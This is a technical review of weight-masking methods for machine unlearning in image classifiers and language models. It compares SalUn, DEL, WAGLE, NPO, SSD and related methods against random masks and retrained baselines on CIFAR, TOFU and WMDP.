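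The difference mask's performance may depend more on its layer shares, the fraction of each layer's weights it selects, than on the subtraction. The mask freed 30.01% of the network, which works out to between 62% and 67% of the weights in each of the first three stages but only 19% in the last. It selected none of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, which holds a fifth of the network's weights. In the control by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, layer shares and the unit of selection accounted for almost half of the improvement over SalUn's random mask. A random mask with the same layer shares as the difference mask might therefore do nearly as well.

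The retrained model is again a weak standard of comparison. The original model trained for 50 passes and reached 89.87% on test images, while the retrained one trained for 35 passes and reached 85.91%. Removing an eighth of the data seems unlikely to lower accuracy by four points on its own, so part of the drop probably comes from the shorter training. A method that preserves more of the original accuracy can then appear to have forgotten too little.

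All of these masks need a lot of retained data, because fine-tuning has to rebuild what the reset destroyed. When Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues fine-tuned on 20,000 retained images instead of 35,000, the test gap rose to 5.91 with DEL's score and 4.68 with the difference score. With 5,000 images, the gaps were 22.79 and 26.62, so the difference score did worse than DEL's score, which it was meant to improve.

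Freezing 70% of the weights does not save much time either. Unlearning with the difference score took 2 minutes and 59 seconds, compared with 4 minutes and 46 seconds for retraining. Selecting the channels took two seconds of the unlearning time, and fine-tuning took nearly all the rest.

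## Removing a whole class: random masks that match SalUn's

In the DEL control, each informed mask brought forget accuracy at least five points closer to the target than its random counterpart did. Habbati and colleagues ran a similar control on SalUn and found no advantage for its mask. A forgotten class was just as easy to find inside the network after unlearning with SalUn's mask as with a random mask or no mask.

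They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and removed one whole class at a time, such as all the airplanes. They started three unlearning runs from each trained network: one with SalUn's mask at a budget of 50%, one with a random mask of the same size, and one with no mask, so every weight could change. All three runs trained on wrong labels for ten passes, with the learning rate of 0.013 that Fan and colleagues released for SalUn. The random mask matched SalUn's even though a shared learning rate can put a random mask at a disadvantage.

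The experiment covered ten classes from each dataset, with three random seeds per class. When a whole class is removed, the correct forget accuracy is zero, and all three kinds of run reached it. Forget accuracy therefore didn't differ between masks, so the main comparison is of what the networks still encoded.

### Finding a class that the network no longer names

A ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, and its final classification layer uses them to compute a score for each class. A network may stop predicting "cat" because cat photographs no longer have similar features, or because the classification layer no longer maps those features to that class. Forget accuracy is zero in both cases.

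A linear probe can distinguish these cases. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a new classification layer on its features, using the correct labels for every class, including the forgotten one. The score is the new layer's accuracy on the forgotten class.

Prototype recovery needs far fewer labelled images. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, introduced it as an attack that averages the features of a few forgotten images and uses this average, the prototype, to restore the class. For an image with features f and a class with prototype p, the squared distance is

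|f − p|² = |f|² − 2 f·p + |p|²

The term |f|² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest 2 f·p − |p|². This score is linear, so an attacker can write it into the classification layer without any training. Ha and colleagues found that even a single image can work. Habbati and colleagues built each prototype from five images and measured how many other images of the class it recovered.

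The two measures can disagree because prototype recovery requires the forgotten images to form a compact cluster, while a probe only requires a boundary between them and the retained images. Suppose three forgotten images have the features (0, 1), (5, 1) and (10, 1), while all images of two retained classes lie close to (1, 0) and (9, 0). A probe with its boundary at a height of 0.5 gets all three right. The prototype of the forgotten images is (5, 1), but the first image is 5 units from it and only 1.4 from (1, 0), and the last is just as far from the prototype and just as close to (9, 0). Prototype recovery is therefore one in three.

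### What remained after unlearning

These are the average rates of prototype recovery, in percent:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the class was almost as recoverable after unlearning as in the original network, whichever mask the run used. The untrained network provides a baseline for how well the class can be recovered from colour and texture alone.

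Habbati and colleagues used two one-sided tests to check whether the two masks work equally well. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. They set a margin of five percentage points in advance, then checked whether the data ruled out a difference of five points or more in either direction between SalUn's mask and the random one. Each class counted as one observation, averaged over its three seeds.

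On CIFAR-10, the mean difference was −0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 calculated from the per-class results. The mean is more than seven standard errors from either limit of the margin, and with ten classes the test requires only 1.83. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to +0.5, well inside the margin.

On CIFAR-100 the same calculation gives an interval from about −5.8 to +3.5. This crosses the lower limit, so the test can't establish that the masks are equivalent, but it gives no sign that they differ either. Results for individual classes varied widely between seeds. With the random mask, recovery for tanks was 54.5%, 13.1% and 29.9% across the three seeds. Habbati and colleagues estimate that settling the comparison would have required about 40 classes.

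Prototype recovery also detects little on CIFAR-100, where all the unlearned networks score about as low as the retrained one. Many of the hundred classes look alike and have overlapping features, so five images make a poor prototype for any one of them.

The linear probe varies much less. Its scores for the three kinds of run differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, and every comparison passed the equivalence test. But the test's five-point margin is too generous for this measure, because it is nearly as wide as the gap between SalUn and retraining. On CIFAR-10, the probe found 98.0% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it found 92.5% and 87.4%. The tiny measured differences are still convincing evidence of equivalence, but passing the test adds little.

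Those retraining scores also change what a high probe score means. A simple classifier can pick out most cats using the features of a network that never trained on cats, because features that serve dogs and deer also describe cats. Only the amount by which a probe score exceeds the retrained network's score can count as a trace of the forgotten data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found that a probe could still identify forgotten classes after several unlearning methods, but they treat the probe as a sanity check rather than a full comparison with retraining.

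*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) independently compares SalUn's mask with no mask. When one CIFAR-10 class was removed, the probe's accuracy on that class was 92.6% after SalUn, 92.5% after random labelling without a mask, and 77.4% after retraining. A nearest-centre test similar to prototype recovery gave 93.7% with SalUn's mask and 80.3% without it. With three classes removed, the order reversed (68.5% with the mask and 73.2% without), so the first difference is unlikely to be a consistent effect of the mask. For one CIFAR-100 class, the probe was even more accurate after retraining (85.2%) than after SalUn (77.8%). Gao and colleagues did not test a random mask.

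### The wrong labels were probably not random

Habbati and colleagues describe their algorithm as random labelling, but the mistakes they report make this doubtful. After unlearning with SalUn's mask, the networks classified 83% of airplanes as automobiles, 96% of automobiles as birds, and 95% of horses as ships. Each class was mistaken for the next one in the dataset's standard list, and trucks, the last class, were mistaken for airplanes, the first. On CIFAR-100, the networks mostly classified apples as aquarium fish and pears as pickup trucks, again the next classes in alphabetical order.

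The paper attributes this to the geometry of the features, because images from each forgotten CIFAR-10 class were classified as the same other class under all three masks. But horses were classified as ships, which they don't resemble. It seems much more likely that the code replaced each label with the next one in CIFAR-10's class order, where ship follows horse.

The comparison between masks is still fair, because all three runs would have had the same labels. But a single replacement label is easier to learn than random ones. The network can assign a whole cluster the new label without breaking it up, which may be part of why the forgotten classes stayed so compact. Truly random labels might have left weaker traces and possibly produced a larger difference between masks.

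### Other budgets

The experiment also covered three classes from each dataset at budgets of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask and the random one gave similar results at every budget, with small differences in both directions. Results on CIFAR-100 were noisier, and SalUn's mask had no consistent advantage.

The sweep is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the paper describes its outcomes only in words, without giving forget or retain accuracy at each budget. A random mask at 10% could have lowered accuracy on the remaining classes, or left the class partly unforgotten at the output, and prototype recovery might not have shown it. The paper also doesn't report retain accuracy for the three main kinds of run, although protecting the other classes is the usual reason for using a mask.

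To support the sweep, Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with an independent random mask on all ten classes. At each budget r, the overlap was within 0.0005 of r/(2 − r), the value expected by chance. They conclude that SalUn's mask is statistically indistinguishable from a random one.

That does not follow, because an independent random mask overlaps with any other mask only by chance, however good that other mask is. Suppose five weights in a ten-weight network matter, and a perfect selection rule finds all five. A random choice of five weights will still include 2.5 of them on average. The measured overlap confirms that the random masks were random, and it would have been the same if SalUn's rule had been perfect.

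### How different the masks for two classes are

Comparing masks for different classes is more informative. At a budget of 50%, the masks for two CIFAR-10 classes had an average overlap of 0.397, against 1/3 expected by chance, so they shared about 57% of their weights where two random masks would share 50%. On CIFAR-100 the overlap was 0.405.

Habbati and colleagues read this as evidence that SalUn picks largely the same weights for every class. Their "specificity index" rescales the overlap so that chance scores 0 and identical masks score 1, and they treat the value of about 0.10 as a sign of weak specificity. But a score that far below 1 means that the masks for two classes are mostly different.

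Their other argument is that a class's mask overlaps just as much with one computed from the retain set, at 0.395. But the retain set consists of the other classes, so one would expect the same result if each class had its own mask. When they scrambled the labels but kept the same images, the overlap rose to 0.674, or about 81% of the weights in common. The mask therefore depends heavily on which images are used to compute it.

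The mask could still depend on quirks of those particular images rather than on anything general about the class. Computing one mask from half of the cat photographs and another from the rest would help test this. If the two overlapped no more than a cat mask and a dog mask do, the selection would be mostly noise. Either way, the main result becomes more interesting because quite different sets of weights led to the same outcome.

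A second selection rule ranks weights by their average squared gradient, known as the diagonal Fisher information. It reached 93.4% prototype recovery on CIFAR-10, but its masks shared about 91% of their weights with SalUn's on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. Since the two rules chose nearly the same weights, the second adds less to the comparison than a distinct rule would.

### Is the gradient really concentrated in late layers?

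Habbati and colleagues argue that the masks do equally well because they all act on the same late part of the network. Their evidence is that, on CIFAR-10, the last two stages of the network and the classification layer hold about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set before masking.

They measured 92% of the gradient in these parts but didn't compare that with the parts' share of the weights. Those parts hold about 94% of the network's weights, so a gradient spread evenly over all the weights would put slightly more there than they measured.

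| Part of the network | Weights | Squared gradient | SalUn's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, stages 1 and 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Stage 3 | 19% | 9% | 21% |
| Stage 4 and classification layer | 75% | 83% | 72% |

The squared gradient is only mildly concentrated in the last stage. The early layers also have about 1.3 times the network's average squared gradient per weight. On CIFAR-100 the late layers hold only 81% of the squared gradient, so an early weight has more than three times the average. The 92% averages three seeds, one above 99% and the other two below 90%.

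The gradient under the wrong labels, which drives the unlearning, supports the argument better. On CIFAR-10, about 99% of it falls in the late layers, so an early weight gets only about a sixth of the average. But on CIFAR-100 the late layers get 89%, again less than their share of the weights, and the probe still showed the same equivalence between masks, so concentration can hardly be the general explanation.

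SalUn's mask and a random one do work in the same part of the network, but mainly because most of the weights are there.

### Forgetting with the last stage frozen

Habbati and colleagues also tested their explanation directly. They froze the last stage and the classification layer and updated only the layers before them, a budget of 24.8%. If forgetting depended on the late weights, this should have prevented it.

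Forget accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, even with the later layers frozen. Changing the early layers changes the input to the frozen ones, which is enough to alter the network's output. Training took longer than with SalUn, with a median of two to three passes on CIFAR-100 instead of one. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 72–74%, about the same as after retraining.

| Network | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype, CIFAR-10 | Prototype, CIFAR-100 |
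|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage frozen | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| SalUn's mask | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the choice of weights did make a large difference to prototype recovery. With the last stage frozen, the forgotten class stayed almost as recoverable as in the original network, while SalUn reduced recovery to the level of a retrained network. Too little training probably wasn't the cause, since tripling the learning rate left recovery at 59.4%. The smaller budget might have contributed, and a random 24.8% mask spread over the whole network would have shown how much.

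Habbati and colleagues regard the lower score as superficial because the probe can still identify the class. An audit based only on prototype recovery would indeed rate SalUn as equal to retraining on CIFAR-100. But an attacker with five photographs would recover less, so the change gives some protection against that attacker, though not against one with enough labelled images to train a probe.

They accept that the result refutes part of their account, since forgetting at the output doesn't require the late layers. A simpler explanation that fits both experiments is that training on wrong labels penalizes only the network's answers, and there are many ways to change an answer while leaving most of the features intact. Gao and colleagues found that training the classification layer alone can remove a class from the output while preserving accuracy on the others. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10,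 that layer has 5,130 weights, a budget of 0.05%.

A random 50% mask frees about half the weights in that layer and in every other layer. On average it also captures half of the squared gradient, so no selection rule can make the first small step more than twice as effective as a random mask does. An advantage of that size could easily disappear over a run of ten passes, when one is typically enough.

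### Why the DEL control came out differently

The two controls differ in almost every respect:

| | Habbati and colleagues | DEL control |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | One whole class | Half the birds and half the dogs |
| Budget | 50% | 16% |
| Algorithm | Training on wrong labels | Reset and fine-tune |
| Main evidence | Traces in the features | Forget accuracy and membership inference |
| Random mask | Spread evenly over all weights | Same share of each layer as the real mask |
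| Benefit of the real mask | None detected | 5.0 to 5.7 points of forget accuracy |

The unlearning algorithm probably matters most. Random labelling pushes every free weight towards forgetting, so it can work even with a badly chosen mask, whereas resetting can't make up for a mask that misses the important weights. With the critical-channels mask, for example, the network forgot far too little after resetting but nearly enough after random labelling.

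The forget sets also differ in difficulty. Removing a whole class only requires the network to stop giving one answer, which changing a tiny part of it can achieve. When the forget set is half the birds, forget accuracy has to match a target well above zero, so the choice of mask can help or harm more, and a gap of a few points is visible.

A good rule can also beat a random mask by more at the smaller budget. In one small step, it can have up to about six times the random mask's effect at 16%, compared with twice at 50%. The sweep down to 10% suggests that a smaller budget alone did not give SalUn an advantage, but this evidence covers only three classes and only the features.

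Differences in the kind of random mask can't explain the disagreement. The DEL masks beat layer-matched random masks, which are normally harder to beat than the kind SalUn failed to beat. The two kinds also differ little for SalUn, because its mask divides the budget among layers almost in proportion to their size.

The choice of measures leaves a larger uncertainty. The DEL control did not examine features, so its real masks may have left as many internal traces as the random ones. We also can't tell from a forget accuracy of 0% in every run whether SalUn's choice of weights helps with scattered photographs. Training on wrong labels for half the birds, with real and random masks at both 16% and 50%, would separate the effect of the budget from that of the algorithm. A probe on the same networks would show whether any advantage extends to the features.

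## WAGLE: language models that need most of their weights free to change

Large language models rarely have a retrained model to compare against, because retraining is expensive and the exact training documents behind a piece of knowledge are hard to find (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Their method, WAGLE (short for "weight attribution-guided LLM unlearning"), chooses which weights of a language model to change. On one benchmark, forgetting was most effective with 80% to 95% of the weights free to change, compared with SalUn's usual 50% or DEL's 30%.

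### Invented authors, hazardous knowledge and a gentler loss

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) restored the missing comparison with a retrained model by using invented data. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the model learns about the authors only in this short last stage, repeating the stage without the forgotten ones produces a retrained model with little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and *ICCU* (2026) still uses it.

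TOFU's main measure, "forget quality", is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a rephrased right one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios on the forget set. Above 0.05, the test shows no clear difference between the two models. None of four simple methods, including gradient difference, got Llama-2-7B's forget quality above 0.01 when the model had to forget two authors.

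A second measure, ROUGE-L, is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that a model reproduces in the right order. Llama-2-7B scored 0.985 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, when it knew nothing about the authors, it still scored 0.364, probably because the answers repeat much of the questions' wording. Unlearning that pushes the score close to zero has therefore overshot, since the model now scores well below one that never learned the facts.

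WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Models pick up this knowledge in ordinary pre-training, so there is no retrained model to compare with. The goal is to lower accuracy towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while keeping scores high on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

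Raising the forget loss alone soon reduces a language model to gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame the fact that this loss has no upper limit. Their remedy, NPO, multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that shrinks as the model forgets the example:

factor = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to the answer, q is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. At the start p equals q and the factor is 1, so NPO begins as plain loss-raising. With β at 1, the factor is 0.18 once p has fallen to a tenth of q, and 0.02 at a hundredth. For a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, but in proportion to the number of steps under plain loss-raising. When the task was to forget 20 TOFU authors, NPO with an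 added retain loss was the only method they tested that passed the 0.05 mark and kept most of the model's other abilities.

### How WAGLE scores a weight

The derivation starts with one weight and asks what happens to the forget loss if the weight grows by a small fraction μ. (The forget loss is whatever unlearning tries to minimise. For gradient difference, that is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.) The weight moves by μ × weight, so to first order the forget loss changes by

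μ × weight × forget gradient

The second step brings in the retain set. Jia and colleagues suppose that after the change the model readjusts to minimise its retain loss. Working out the readjustment exactly requires the curvature of that loss for every pair of weights, which is hopeless with 7 billion of them. They assume instead that the curvature is the same number, γ, for every weight and that weights don't interact. The weight then shifts by a further −μ × retain gradient / γ, and this shift changes the forget loss too. Adding the two changes and dropping μ gives

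score = weight × forget gradient − (1/γ) × retain gradient × forget gradient

WAGLE ranks the weights by the magnitude of this score and frees those at the top.

The first term is essentially DEL's weight score, which is higher for weights that the forget set depends on. The second term corrects for the readjustment. When γ is large, the retain loss holds the weight firmly in place and the correction disappears, but the correction dominates when γ is small, as three invented weights show.

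| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Score, γ = 100 | Score, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −7.96 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 1.62 |

Weight A is the only weight that matters for the forget set but not for the retain set. It ranks first with the large γ but last with the small one. Because the ranking ignores the sign, a small γ favours weights that matter for both sets, which is an odd result for a term meant to preserve the model's abilities.

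This can easily happen in practice. Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001 for TOFU and WMDP, so for a weight of 0.02, the second term is larger once the retain gradient exceeds 0.00000002. They reason that TOFU's retain set resembles the data the model has just trained on, so its gradients are small, and so, by their estimate, is its curvature. For two other tasks, forgetting the Harry Potter books and reducing toxic answers, the retain set was general web text and they set γ to 10,000 and 1,000,000, which leaves practically only the weight times the forget gradient. They varied γ on TOFU and Harry Potter, and the results supported their choices. Forgetting improved with smaller values on TOFU and was best at a large value for Harry Potter.

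The derivation also has a gap. A model that can readjust freely will undo any change to a weight. If someone scales a weight from 2 to 2.2 and the retain loss is lowest at 2, readjustment returns the weight to 2 and the forget loss to its original value. The exact answer to the question Jia and colleagues pose is therefore zero for every weight. Their score differs from zero only because the approximation leaves out how the retain gradient changes with the weight. The score may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

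### Budgets of 80% to 95%

Jia and colleagues first tried Wanda, a rule from model compression that keeps a weight if it is large and usually receives large inputs. The rule does not use the forget set. With NPO on TOFU, freeing fewer weights with the Wanda mask sharply reduced forgetting but preserved more of the model's other abilities.

With WAGLE's own score, forgetting on TOFU was best when between 80% and 95% of the weights were allowed to change, and the best percentage depended on the loss. The paper discusses this share under the heading of "sparsity", even though it counts the weights that may change.

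The way the paper scores forgetting probably favours large budgets. The score averages four quantities, and for each of them more always counts as better:

- a "forget quality" that differs from TOFU's, since it is 1 minus the p-value from comparing one model's truth ratios on the forget set with its ratios on the retain set;
- a membership inference score;
- the share of forget-set questions the model gets wrong;
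- 1 minus ROUGE-L on the forget set.

None of the four metrics uses the retrained model as a target, although TOFU supplies one. A mask that kept the unlearned model from forgetting more than the retrained model would therefore only lower the scores.

Every NPO run that forgot well overshot, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.03 or less on the forget set, against 0.364 for a model that had never trained on the authors. In the examples Jia and colleagues print, the NPO models answer a question about a forgotten author with unreadable characters, with or without WAGLE. In Zhang and colleagues' work, NPO models instead produced fluent sentences with wrong details, which is much closer to what a retrained model would do.

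### What the TOFU table shows about chance

In the main TOFU experiment, Jia and colleagues removed 20 authors from Llama-2-7B using three losses: NPO, gradient difference and preference optimisation, which trains the model to give answers such as "I have no knowledge on that subject". Each cell gives the forgetting score, then utility, which is the average of accuracy and ROUGE-L on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The original model scored 0.245 on forgetting and 0.904 on utility.

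| Weights free to change | NPO | Gradient difference | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.723 / 0.889 |
| Random mask | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.719 / 0.877 |
| Largest weights | 0.267 / 0.896 | 0.249 / 0.902 | 0.588 / 0.473 |
| Wanda | 0.329 / 0.863 | 0.275 / 0.882 | 0.663 / 0.706 |
| WAGLE | 0.960 / 0.619 | 0.535 / 0.813 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

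On forgetting, the random mask is within 0.04 of WAGLE under every loss, and within 0.005 with NPO. A better mask can add little when most weights are free to change. At a budget of 80%, the best possible mask makes the first small step 1.25 times as effective as an average random mask does, and at 95% only 1.05 times.

A poor choice of mask can hurt much more than a good one can help. In the ten-weight network used earlier, whose squared gradients add up to 60, a random 80% mask captures 48 on average, the best one captures 58, and one that freezes the two weights with the largest gradients captures only 19. A similar effect may explain the poor result of the rule that frees the largest weights. With gradient difference, that rule scores 0.249, about the same as the untouched model, so it produced almost no forgetting.

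This explanation is uncertain because Jia and colleagues tuned the budget for each task and the table doesn't list it for each row, so the two compression rules may have had fewer free weights. Freeing the largest weights also doesn't always leave the model as it was. With preference optimisation, it lowered accuracy on the retained authors from 0.858 to 0.270, so the model forgot much of what it was meant to keep.

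WAGLE's lead over changing all the weights is small, and much of it comes from "forget quality", a doubtful measure because it depends on a p-value that can vary considerably between runs. With gradient difference, forget quality rose from 0.427 to 0.527, while the wrong-answer and ROUGE-L scores got slightly worse. With preference optimisation, forget quality accounted for more than three quarters of the gain.

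WAGLE's utility results look more impressive under NPO, at 0.619, compared with 0.562 when all weights could change and 0.423 for the random mask. The random mask reduced accuracy on the retained authors to 0.313, compared with 0.525 when every weight could change, but accuracy on world facts was practically the same (0.680 and 0.671). So choosing the weights carefully may protect the knowledge closest to the forgotten material.

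But it is hard to see why freezing a random 5% to 20% of the weights would lower utility by 14 points with NPO when it lowered utility by about one point or less with the other two losses. NPO was destroying the model in these runs, and small differences in tuning or chance could determine how much damage it had done when training stopped. If those differences can produce a 14-point gap, they can also produce WAGLE's six-point gain over changing all the weights. The table averages several runs but doesn't report how much they varied.

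The results on WMDP, with the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr, are better for WAGLE. These are accuracies in percent, with the WMDP column averaging biology and computer security:

| Loss | Weights free to change | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untouched model | 54.0 | 58.2 |
| Gradient difference | All | 34.4 | 44.6 |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE | 31.3 | 55.3 |
| NPO | All | 31.3 | 37.5 |
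| NPO | WAGLE | 29.7 | 50.3 |

WAGLE forgot more and kept 11 to 13 points more general knowledge. The experiment had no random mask for comparison, so we can't tell whether the choice of weights mattered. The NPO run with all weights free also balanced its two losses differently.

When WAGLE freed 80% of the weights on TOFU, it selected most heavily from the layers that process each word separately and from two of the four kinds of attention matrix. It also selected more from the early to middle layers of the network than from later ones. Computing the mask took about four minutes. Unlearning took about thirty minutes, the same as without a mask.

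### Letting a threshold set the budget

WAGLE's budget is a setting that someone has to search for. Some rules fix a threshold on importance instead, and the number of free weights follows from the data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed one for image classifiers. A weight's importance is its average squared gradient. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) selects a weight if

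importance for the forget set > α × importance for all training data

and multiplies it by

λ × importance for all training data / importance for the forget set

or by 1 if that ratio is larger. Their usual settings for a ResNet-18 were α = 10 and λ = 1. A weight 20 times as important for the forget set then shrinks to a twentieth of its value, and one that is nine times as important stays as it was. No training follows, and once the importances for all the data are on file, SSD doesn't need the retain set again.

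SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget the rocket images in CIFAR-100. It took two minutes, compared with thirty minutes for retraining. The results are for a ResNet-18 on three kinds of forget set. The attack score is the share of forgotten images that the attack classifies as seen in training, so a high score means traces of them remain.

| Forget set | Measure | Original | Retrained | SSD |
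|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rockets | Forget accuracy | 80.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All rockets | Attack score | 93.40 | 1.04 | 2.20 |
| Sea pictures within a broader class | Forget accuracy | 96.27 | 91.47 | 75.35 |
| Sea pictures within a broader class | Attack score | 90.80 | 52.09 | 21.80 |
| 100 random images | Forget accuracy | 95.30 | 94.10 | 93.61 |
| 100 random images | Attack score | 75.78 | 74.22 | 72.65 |

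The rocket result is excellent for so few weights, and SSD kept more accuracy on the other classes than retraining did (74.54% against 72.83%). The random images are a weak test, because the original model is already so close to the retrained one. SSD overshot badly on the sea pictures. On a vision transformer, where Foster and colleagues set α to 25, it undershot, leaving an attack score of 82.20 against 65.96 for retraining. The threshold therefore still needs tuning, much as a budget does. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a later variant that divides each weight's ratio by the highest ratio in its layer. The threshold then selects the weights that stand out within their layer, even if none of them is unusually important to the forget set.

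In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the ratio to language models that also take images. They wanted a model to stop recognising a person's face but keep what it knows about the person from text. Their mask lets a weight change if it is at least as important for questions about the faces to be forgotten as for everything the model should keep, including text about the same people. They used gradient difference as the unlearning algorithm.

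On a benchmark of invented people, the masked method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the faces it was meant to forget from 45.8% to 31.2%, while unmasked gradient difference cut it only to 40.0%. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the masked method cut accuracy from 55.2% to 44.0%, and the unmasked method cut it to 54.4%. The unmasked method also lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the faces it should have kept by 17 points, while the masked method didn't lower it at all.

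The mask is probably not the only reason. All methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited some of them badly, and the comparison did not include a random mask. The mask also drew on text questions that the other methods never used. The mask applies only to the step that raises the forget loss. The retain loss can still change every weight, so the parameter budget in the strict sense is 100%.

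### Allowing only updates that agree

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, use the same two gradients as the second term of WAGLE's score, but they look only at the signs. Their Disruption Masking lets a weight change if its unlearning gradient and its retain gradient have the same sign. For a free weight, the first-order change in the retain loss is

−step size × unlearning gradient × retain gradient

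which is negative whenever the signs agree. Every update it allows therefore lowers the retain loss slightly, at least for a small step. WAGLE's ranking by magnitude discards exactly this information. A weight on which the two losses conflict can rank as high as one on which they agree.

The mask changes at every step, based on a running average of recent retain gradients so that a single batch of text doesn't determine the sign. If the signs were unrelated, about half the weights under consideration would be free at any step, and nearly all of them would change at some point during training. The method therefore has no fixed parameter budget. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* also abandons the fixed mask and instead learns one during training, so that weights with little influence change slightly and then freeze while influential ones keep changing.

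Sondej and colleagues tested whether forgetting lasts by unlearning a subject, fine-tuning the model on it again, and measuring how much came back. An automated search ran hundreds of trials to tune each variant, rejecting any that damaged other abilities beyond a small limit. On language models with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion weights, their full method beat an earlier method, TAR, by 40%, and the mask accounted for most of the improvement. Besides using the mask, the method trains a copy of the model to relearn the subject, takes the unlearning gradients from that copy, and changes only certain layers.

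There is no random mask here either, but the comparison without a mask is close to one. Updating a new random half of the weights at every step has, on average, the same effect as halving the step size, which the search could already adjust. The sign rule's advantage is therefore probably real.

In the informal progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, the same researchers describe an earlier rule that targeted a small fixed percentage of weights, those that mattered most for the forget set and least for the retain set. It helped somewhat, but they replaced it with the sign rule. They also found that deleting single weights worked much better than deleting whole neurons, the opposite of DEL's results with resetting channels.

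The report gives an example of why selective unlearning is hard. Making a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" also made it less likely to name Rome as the capital of Italy, with an effect about 75% as strong. The training had apparently also affected how the model processes the word "capital". A commenter objected that one of the plots made the unmasked method look needlessly destructive, since better settings should have kept the retain loss from rising. The researchers agreed that a smaller learning rate would have helped, though training would have taken much longer. They also called the drop in WMDP accuracy underwhelming.

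### SIMU: 0.6% of the neurons or 90%

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) uses a threshold to select neurons in the layers that process each word separately, on the theory that these layers store facts. It scores each neuron by raising its activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the forget-set loss. A neuron is "critical" if its score exceeds a set fraction of the highest score in its layer. Gradient difference then updates the critical neurons and the attention layers, using an optimiser that also estimates curvature.

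The resulting masks differ greatly in size. On TOFU, the rule selected 722 of 131,072 neurons in LLaMA2-7B, or 0.6%, and 29,554 of 32,768 in OLMo-1B, or 90%. The difference in thresholds, 0.3 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.1 for OLMo-1B, isn't the main cause. On LUME, a second benchmark with invented personal data and real documents, the thresholds were swapped and the shares were still 1.4% and 70%. Because the rule compares each neuron with the highest-scoring one in its layer, it selects few when one neuron scores far above the rest. Agarwal and colleagues take the small masks to mean that the larger model concentrates the forgotten material in fewer neurons.

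Even the 0.6% mask isn't a small parameter budget, because the attention layers stay free and hold about a third of LLaMA2-7B's weights. These are the TOFU results, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Neurons free to change | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | All | 10.25 | 72.25 | 82.05 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Critical only | 20.00 | 78.00 | 82.90 |
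| OLMo-1B | All | 22.75 | 78.00 | 38.46 |
| OLMo-1B | Critical only | 10.25 | 75.50 | 42.74 |

With the mask, LLaMA2-7B forgot less of the targeted material but kept more of the rest, and the paper's overall score barely changed (0.7957 without the mask and 0.7963 with it). On LUME, the mask raised the same model's knowledge score on retained material from 0.62 to 0.71, and the model reproduced even less of the forgotten text.

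Agarwal and colleagues also varied the threshold for OLMo-1B on LUME. Retention and the overall score mostly improved as fewer neurons were free to change, which seems to contradict WAGLE's better results with large budgets. But the attention layers were free to change at every threshold, and those changes may have produced enough of the forgetting that changing the neurons mainly did damage. In another test, excluding neurons that were also important for the retain set made the results slightly worse, contrary to the reasoning behind SSD.

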